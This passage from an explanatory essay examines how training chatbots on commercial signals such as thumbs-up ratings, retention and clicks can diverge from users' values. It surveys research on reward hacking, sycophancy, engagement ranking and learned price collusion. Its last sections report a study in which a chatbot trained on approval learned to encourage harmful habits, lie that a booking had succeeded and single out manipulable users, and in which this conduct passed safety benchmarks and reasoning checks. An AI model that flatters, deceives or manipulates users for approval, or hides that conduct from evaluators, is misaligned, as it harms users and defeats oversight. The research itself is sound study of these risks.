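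Under the drift penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the bakery chatbot flatters 0.9% of the time and the average V is 0.915, slightly above its starting value of 0.909. With β at 0.05, it flatters 6% of the time and the average V is 0.89. With β at 0.02, it flatters 90% of the time and the average V is 0.37. The penalty limits the total drift, but it penalizes a drift towards warmth as much as an equally large drift towards flattery, so finding a safe β requires measuring V.

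In the OpenAI experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that more data allows only a little more optimisation, because the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify at most about ten times as many candidates in best-of-n sampling. In their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a logarithmic curve fitted the best achievable gold reward far better than a straight line did. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in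 place of human raters, and selected or reweighted sampled replies rather than training a chatbot, so the rule remains untested on real users.

Neither set of experiments covers a problem that matters for commercial signals, which is that the labels themselves can conflict with what people value. The labels came from the gold model, so the smaller reward models' only errors were in predicting its scores, and more data reduces those errors. When the labels are clicks, more data only makes the reward model better at predicting clicks. AdLlama's irrelevant or repetitive late-stage ads look like prediction errors, since few people would click on them. But a perfect click predictor would still score the invented bookshop's "before it sells out" text higher, even if the claim were false.

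### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm can result when a proxy leaves out something people care about. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. A machine optimises a proxy that counts only some of them, and stops only when the proxy can go no higher. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once the machine has used all of it, more of one attribute means less of another.

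The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four values. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the feed starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being (starting values invented for this illustration). Utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the machine shifts resources towards the proxy, it reaches a point where every attribute is 5 and utility is 20, the highest possible. The machine continues because the proxy is only 10 and can go higher. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. The proxy and the utility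 are now both 14.1, and the person is worse off than at the start.

Any resources left in diversity or well-being could go to revenue instead, so the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. How much the person loses depends on how low that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls below any given level if the minimum is low enough. Their proof assumes that every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, this can be guaranteed by diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of revenue adds less to utility relative to the resources it uses.

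Chatbots only partly meet these assumptions. In the bakery example, encouragement and accuracy don't compete for a fixed budget at first, because the warm honest answer scores higher on both than the plain one. They start to compete when the answer is as long as the reader will tolerate and a paragraph about shop names replaces one about rent. Training also normally stops before the reward reaches its maximum. Although a user can still lose all her savings, V lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot fall without limit.

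The theorem assumes that the omitted attributes have no effect on the proxy, and this is the assumption that fails most clearly. When users can check accuracy, as they can with code, it affects their thumbs-up ratings. The theorem fits better when they can't check it, for instance if the chatbot gets next year's rent wrong, or when the harm falls on someone else, such as the husband whose name is on the loan.

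In the same model, utility can keep rising if the person replaces the proxy often enough, each time with one that includes the attributes that matter most at that point. This requires that the machine not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. Companies do roughly this when they revise their rewards between releases. In the model, however, the person who revises the proxy is also the one harmed when it is wrong.

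### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxy rewards that are not hackable. A proxy is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise it while lowering the true reward. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward.

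Safety is much harder to achieve for a language model, which assigns probabilities to answers, than for that robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose a thorough answer, with an R of 0.75 and a V of 0.96, replaces the flattering one. R and V now rank all three answers in the same order, but a change of policy can still raise R and lower V. A policy that always gives the warm answer averages 0.60 on R and 0.95 on V, while one that gives the plain and thorough answers equally often averages 0.625 on R and 0.93 on V.

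Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When all probabilistic policies are considered, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, leaving aside rewards that are the same for every policy. In a case like the bakery question, where the model writes a single reply, the differences between possible replies' proxy scores would have to be proportional to the differences between their true scores, which is unlikely for any thumbs-up score.

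Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. Their definition counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other, and even if the loss is tiny, as in the coin-flip example. The result also doesn't hold for finite sets of policies. If a company has four finished models and releases one, some imperfect proxies will rank them without ever contradicting V. To find out whether retention is one of these proxies, the company would have to measure V for all four models.

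### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Economists studied a similar problem long before machine learning. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee or verify everything, and drafting costs money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete reward would need the right score for every possible pair of prompt and reply.

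Rewarding what is easy to measure can damage what is hard to measure. If a garage pays its mechanics for each repair, they have a reason to tell customers that sound brakes need replacing. The garage can count repairs but can't easily check whether a diagnosis was honest. In such cases, economists advise weakening the incentive tied to the measure, for example by paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to give thumbs-up ratings less weight in training.

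People also fill the gaps in contracts without being told. A removal worker walks around a vase even if the contract mentions only boxes, because breaking it could get her sued, damage her reputation and make her feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A chatbot is somewhere in between. Its reward function doesn't cover how people treat vases or each other, but it has learned a good deal about both from its training text, and the drift penalty helps to preserve what it learned.

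The comparison with contracts also gives a reason to use commercial signals. When a contract can't cover everything, the best solution may be to sell the firm to the worker, who then bears the full consequences of her decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a program that tags photographs on a social network might also receive rewards for the size of the network and penalties for bad publicity. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, an accuracy score would have counted it as one more error, but the offence probably lost the company users and goodwill. Rewards tied to revenue can therefore reflect values that a narrow technical measure omits.

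### What commerce adds

Training objectives can conflict with human values even when no commercial motive is involved. If every practical reward is a hackable proxy and every contract is incomplete, the same theorems would apply to a charity that trained a chatbot on volunteers' ratings, so it may seem pointless to single out commercial signals. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested learned from people's preferences, with no revenue in the objective, and still scored agreement with the user's mistake higher on a sizeable minority of questions.

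A commercial motive does affect who gains from the conflict. Meta had a financial reason to fix AdLlama's late-stage ads, which would have lost clicks, but it has much less financial reason to remove a misleading phrase that attracts them. In the bakery example, suppose R tracks revenue and each hundredth of a point is worth $1 million a year. Replacing the flattering answer with the warm honest one would then cost the company $15 million a year. The charity might make the same mistake, but it would lose little by correcting the mistake once it noticed.

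A commercial signal differs from other proxies because the gap between R and V can itself be profitable, which weakens the motive to close it and can weaken the motive to look for it. One reason economists give for incomplete contracts is that a party who knows about a gap may keep quiet because raising it would make the deal less favourable to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that this applies to designers and their machines, which don't bargain with each other. It applies more easily to a company and its customers, because the company sees the results of its A/B tests and the customers don't.

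The argument applies only to gaps that remain profitable. If flattery leads subscribers to cancel, it loses money in the long run, and a company that notices has good reason to stop it. That reason is weak when customers never discover the harm, can't trace it to the chatbot, or aren't the ones harmed. Some harm also comes after the customer has left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant whose objective ends when the user disengages, so any later harm from its advice falls on the user alone. Subscription revenue is similar, because a former customer pays nothing whether the chatbot helped or harmed her.

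This is an argument about incentives, and none of these theoretical works shows an AI company knowingly leaving a gap open because it is profitable. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but by then the gap had become public and embarrassing. Staff, regulators and competitors can push a company to give up profitable behaviour, and non-commercial developers also have temptations, such as a high place on a public leaderboard. Better evidence would come from comparing how long companies take to fix known faults that lose them money and known faults that make them money.

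## Whether users reward what they value

The second premise was built into the invented scores for the bakery replies, which gave the flattering reply a high commercial score and a low score on human values. Real users may reward flattery less than those scores imply. If people mostly reward what is good for them, commercial signals and human values will usually rank replies in the same order, and training on either will serve both.

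### The argument for harmony

A student who finally understands a proof after ten minutes with a chatbot will probably bring it the next one. If its explanations keep failing her, she can go to a tutor or a rival product, and she pays for a subscription only while she expects it to be worth the money. Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people show what they value by what they choose when they have alternatives. On this view, return visits and renewals measure human values quite well, and a company that trains on them serves its users by pursuing its own income.

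There are good reasons to think that users reward what they value. Users spend time or money on their choices, so those choices are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. A company that relies on them also doesn't have to decide what a good life is. When users can check the result immediately, as with code, the claim is probably close to correct.

What users reward is weaker evidence of what they value when they act on impulse or can't tell good advice from bad. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites experiments that induced people to stay off social media. The participants did not seem less happy without it, and some seemed happier. That would be surprising if the hours they spent on it each day showed how much they valued it.

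### Potato chips and salad

A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips without really deciding to. If the host concludes that she loves chips, he will refill the bowl, though she may be hoping he moves it to another room. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been the right response.

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a platform whose owners want only to make users happy but can observe only what users do. Any conflict in the model therefore comes from the owners misreading that behaviour rather than from greed.

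The user in the model has two parts. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item (a post, say, or a video) whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 thinks ahead, and its judgement counts as the user's welfare. It decides whether to open the app at all, and it can end a session only when system 1 isn't already reaching for the next item. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while the user is still interested.
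- W is the value of whatever she would otherwise do with the time.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that she still has an interest in more.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item sets off the impulse to take another.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W from each item. After that she gets nothing from the items and loses W on each one, but she stays until an item fails to trigger the impulse, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. So

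net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

Suppose a video app has v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and its engineers can change only the moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
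| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engineers who tested each change by session length would see steady improvement down to the fourth row, and then the user would quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. The user does eventually leave, as a defender of revealed preference can fairly point out, but in this model she leaves only after further use has cancelled out everything she gained from the app.

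The engineers can't solve the problem by studying session length more closely, because sessions of the same length can bring different benefits. In the table, a 13-video session brings a benefit of 2, but with no moreishness and a span of about 0.92, a session of that length would bring 6.5.

Moreishness isn't always bad, however. Enjoyable things are often hard to put down, so Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content whose value rises with its moreishness. If v in the example is 1.5 + 0.4p, the net benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, so longer sessions mean a happier user over that range. The net benefit then falls, reaching zero just below p = 0.9.

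In the model, return visits are a better measure of what users value than session length, because system 2 makes the decision to open the app. That fits the results from Chai, where the reward for longer conversations did worst of the three on retention. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some net benefit, with little indication of how much. The model also assumes that users predict their own behaviour accurately. Someone who has forgotten how the last session ended may return to an app that leaves her worse off.

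All this is theory, and it leaves out how habits build up over time. A chatbot also differs from a feed because many people ask it one question and stop. But a reply that ends by offering to do one more thing works a little like the next video in a feed.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Twitter, now called X, provides evidence on whether what users engage with differs from what they say they want. In 2023 its main feed ranked tweets by predicting how each user would react, such as by replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this feed than with one that listed the newest tweets first.

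Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

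Each participant in the audit judged tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order, so the study compares two sets of tweets seen by the same person rather than users randomly assigned to different feeds. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 moves an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

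| Engagement ranking compared with newest-first | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

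The last two rows matter most for the second premise. Across all tweets, engagement ranking was slightly better than the newest-first list at giving people what they said they wanted, which is consistent with the harmony argument. For political tweets it was worse. The algorithm picked angrier and more partisan tweets, and readers said they preferred those in the newest-first list.

Readers of the engagement feed reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, assuming that a company testing for retention would end up favouring pleasant content. A feed can apparently hold attention by intensifying both pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

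The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the ten with the most points. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

A drawback was that most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same. People seem to object to abuse mainly when it is aimed at them. In another version, Milli and colleagues added a value that participants had not asked for, by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This reduced hostile content a lot without showing readers more from their own side.

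The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected, so a real feed with millions to choose from might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit measured people's feelings right after they read the tweets. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over up to three months. There is therefore better evidence that engagement ranking shows people political content they don't want than that it changes their attitudes.

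### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbot users can ask for exactly what they want, which should help them reward what they value. But they often ask for advice because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to rate the advice well.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about behaviour towards other people. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. In one case, described by the technology news site The Decoder, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins "unfortunate".

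The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where members had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Afterwards, all participants rated, mostly on seven-point scales, how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends, and what they thought of the adviser.

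After the live chats, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than people whose chatbot had disagreed. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, a drop of 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault if the chatbot had been critical, compared with 50% if it had taken their side.

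Participants in the live chats rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company choosing between the two chatbots by any of these measures would have picked the one whose users were less willing to apologise.

The size of that gap is hard to interpret because neither chatbot was both tactful and honest. For the live chats in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The first endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, but few companies would release the second. Almost anyone would rate eight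 rounds of condemnation lower than eight rounds of support. The experiments don't show how either version would compare with a warm and honest reply like the one in the bakery example. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

No one judged who had been right in the participants' own quarrels, and some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes can be judged against the forum's verdict, though it reflects the norms of one mostly American community.

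Participants also described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. This damages the revealed-preference argument more directly. Choosing a flattering chatbot reveals a taste for flattery only if people recognize the flattery, and these participants seem to have thought they were getting an independent opinion.

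### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Experiments like these can't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, for what they call disempowerment. By their definition, a conversation disempowers a user if it makes her beliefs less accurate, or leads her to judgements or actions that don't fit her own values.

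A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for this to happen. A chatbot that confirms a user's belief that the government is following her has severe potential to distort her view of reality. One that tells her whether her boyfriend is a bad person may replace her moral judgement with its own, and one that writes every message she sends him may replace her actions with its own. Claude models classified the transcripts, which protected users' privacy. Their ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

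Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. This supports the view that commercial signals agree with users' interests on most requests and conflict with them mainly in personal advice.

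Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of distorted beliefs, moral judgements and actions, and was consistent across subject areas.

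The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average when users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". It was above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of those users never expressed regret, even after acting on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Users can give a thumbs-down for a harm they notice, but those who are successfully deceived think they were served well.

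These are correlations. People who ask a chatbot to settle a moral question may just like getting a straight answer, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same question. Ratings came only from users who chose to give them. Sharma and colleagues concede that the pattern could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

They also found that a reward model need not favour disempowering replies, even when users often give them a thumbs-up. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and used best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked from up to 32 of Claude's answers. Choosing from more candidates did not raise the share of disempowering replies much, but it did not lower it much either.

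### Who decides what is good for the user?

If a user planning to open a bakery asks for encouragement and gets a lecture about rent, somebody at the company has decided that her wish doesn't count. This is paternalistic, and some of the research is open to the same objection. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the preferences of system 2, the deliberative part of the mind, are the user's "actual" preferences. But a man who watches silly videos all evening may call it a waste the next morning only because he thinks he ought to, so his regret isn't obviously more authentic than his enjoyment was.

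Sharma and colleagues argue that a chatbot disempowers a user even if it replaces her values with better ones and the change is well meant. They also argue that deferring to an expert is often reasonable. But the same objection could be made against their own test. When a user asked for a moral verdict, their grader counted a direct answer as disempowering and rated favorably a refusal or a reply that turned the question back to the user's own values. Many people would find such replies evasive, and they might be right to rate them lower.

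The strength of the objection to the second premise depends on who sets the standard. Milli and colleagues asked users which tweets they wanted, and the users who wrote that a message "wasn't me" were judging by their own standards. In those cases the commercial signal departs from what the same person says she wants, so the conflict doesn't depend on an outsider's judgment. Willingness to apologise is a much more contestable measure. It is usually good in a squabble about housework, but a woman whose partner bullies her may need to hear that she has nothing to be sorry for.

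The objection of paternalism also concerns how a company uses a measurement. A company can learn that users later regret replies they rated thumbs-up without restricting anyone's choices. The host in Kleinberg's example could ask his guest where she would like the bowl. The hard cases are those in which a fully informed user insists on a reply that researchers think is bad for her. In those cases, defenders of revealed preference have the better argument, as long as the reply affects only the user.

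Many people also want warmth or entertainment for its own sake. An hour of banter with a chatbot may be worthwhile simply because it is fun, even if a questionnaire on life satisfaction shows no change a month later. This limits what one can conclude from two randomised trials that Sharma and colleagues cite, in which sustained use of AI for company or personal advice brought no discernible lasting benefit to well-being. The finding does count against the stronger claim that people come back because the advice improves their lives.

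Warmth and flattery are separable, at least in part. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues made some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to make amends, but endorsement of their actions affected both. So a company can offer a kind chatbot without offering one that always agrees.

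### People who never rate the reply

A commercial signal can also go wrong when the user is perfectly rational and knows exactly what she is getting, because some of the consequences fall on other people, who have no way to give feedback. Economists call such effects externalities. If the bakery owner carefully weighs the risk and asks for help persuading her husband to sign the loan, a persuasive script may serve her considered preference very well and still cost him his savings.

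Such people often come up in the conversations with Claude. Replies that risked distorting the user's view of reality were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and those that risked distorting the user's moral judgement were most often about another person's character. Claude had called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing only the user's side, with no chance for the partner to reply. Some users ended relationships because of these judgements, though a few of them may have been right to do so.

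In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, it is also true that a person who doesn't apologise may feel fine even though the other person never gets the apology they are owed. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

Suppose two flatmates disagree about an electricity bill, and each consults a chatbot, is told that the other is being unreasonable, and presses thumbs-up. The approval rate would be 100%, but the dispute would be unresolved. Both flatmates might prefer chatbots to give fair accounts of such disputes, yet each would give a higher rating to an answer that took their side. Better information about what individual users want would not fix this, just as ranking tweets by stated preference left hostility towards the opposing side roughly unchanged.

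Giving weight to third parties in a training objective is not paternalistic, since paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good. A different objection does apply. People go to a lawyer or a close friend partly because that person is on their side, and a chatbot that kept defending the absent husband would be a tiresome adviser. It would also be guessing, because it has only the user's account. Developers who give weight to third parties must therefore judge how much loyalty a user may expect, and they have to base that judgement on something other than her ratings.

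## What controlled training experiments show

Researchers test the third premise, that training moves a model towards the outputs a commercial signal overrates, by comparing the model's behaviour before and after training. The simplest case is a program rewarded directly for profit, because training then targets what the company wants rather than a proxy for it. Customers may lose out, since their losses aren't part of the reward.

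### Pricing programs with profit as the reward

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and each lets a program set its price. In every period, both programs choose one of 15 prices at the same time, customers respond, and each program receives its firm's profit:

reward = (price − cost) × quantity sold

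If a unit costs 1 to make, two firms that compete for each period's customers without looking further ahead will charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.9.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple and fairly old form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit it will eventually earn from each price, given the two prices that the firms charged in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

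new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit now + δ · best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. For example, if α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the current estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best next estimate is 5.20, the updated estimate is 5.04. The program begins by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate. It isn't instructed to cooperate and can't send messages to its rival.

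The programs still learned to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and average profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Where both firms had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the future profits of the firm that made it by 3–4% on average. Through trial and error, the programs had learned what economists call collusion, in which firms keep prices high because each would lose out by cutting them.

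The effect depended on the market:

| Market | Profit gain (0% = competition, 100% = monopoly) |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Two firms that give future profit little weight (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

In early laboratory experiments, groups of three human sellers rarely kept prices up without talking to each other, and groups of four almost never did. Some later experiments found more cooperation.

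The last row of the table serves as a control. A program that gives little weight to future profit has little reason to avoid punishment, and it learned to charge nearly competitive prices. (Up to 12 of the 16 points could come from rounding, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options.) Programs with no memory of past prices also ended up close to competitive pricing. The reward was profit in every case, so a profit reward does not always hurt customers. Competition kept prices low when the programs could not punish each other or had little to gain from it, but training led to high prices when those were more profitable.

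### The dispute about real markets

It is less clear whether this happens outside a simulation. With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to stabilize, which is about eight years if a firm changes its prices every five minutes. The programs began to raise prices much sooner, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered to slightly below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

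Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, the researchers based their estimates on decisions by the brands' headquarters, which individual stations don't control.

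In an earlier working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. For a station that earns 8 cents a litre, that would be about 2 cents more.

That pattern is what learned coordination would produce, since a single program has no other program to coordinate with. Better demand prediction alone explains it less well, because a lone adopter should then have benefited too. But the study can't show how the software worked or whether it learned to punish price cuts, and the researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any fuel brand or software company. In a summary of the work, Clark and Ershov conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition". Calvano, Calzolari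 and colleagues, writing about antitrust policy, call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess. The simulation is therefore good evidence of what a program can learn from a profit reward, and the German data suggest, but don't prove, that something similar has happened in a real market.

### A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up

A chatbot can earn its reward in far more ways than a program that chooses among 15 prices. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval alone. They started with a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to behave safely.

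Trying this on troubled people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so other language models simulated the users. In most of the tests, a second copy of Llama read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less so, without needing two replies to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

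The conversations were of four kinds. Some users described a destructive habit and hoped for support, and others wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. A third group asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The last group wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and these users couldn't see the error message.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, though it sometimes lapsed when users were considering a harmful act and tended to agree with users' politics. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful behavior. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it, the trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing. When the booking tool was broken, it told customers that it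 had made the booking or tried to talk them out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues built the second premise into this experiment by setting up their simulated users to rate harmful support highly, so the results don't show how many real people would do the same. The experiment does test whether earlier safety training still prevents harmful replies when those replies are rewarded, and in these conversations it mostly did not. The training method needed only random variation in the chatbot's answers and small differences in rating to arrive at the harmful replies.

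### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. So in a second experiment, Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. The rest rated it highly for sound advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot saw a short profile of the user, and the profiles of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

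Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This suggests that training had not simply made the model less safe in general, since everyone should then have received worse advice.

The chatbot might have targeted gullible users because it already associated the word "gullible" with manipulation. To rule this out, the researchers removed the word and changed the users' favourite colours, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. With an even mix of the two groups, the chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the chatbot more careful.

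In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations would have far more information about each user.

Such behaviour would be hard to spot in a product. If one conversation in 50 concerned a destructive habit and 2% of those users were gameable, harmful replies would appear in about one conversation in 2,500. In the experiment, even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and with 2% gameable users there was no difference.

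The researchers also let one of the trained models write out private reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts. Training had rewarded only the replies, so the reasoning seems to have shifted to fit them. A developer who checked this reasoning for signs of bad intent could easily miss the problem.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

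Williams and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed in standard safety data, human comparisons between harmful and harmless answers. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training examples. It did improve the chatbot's results on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

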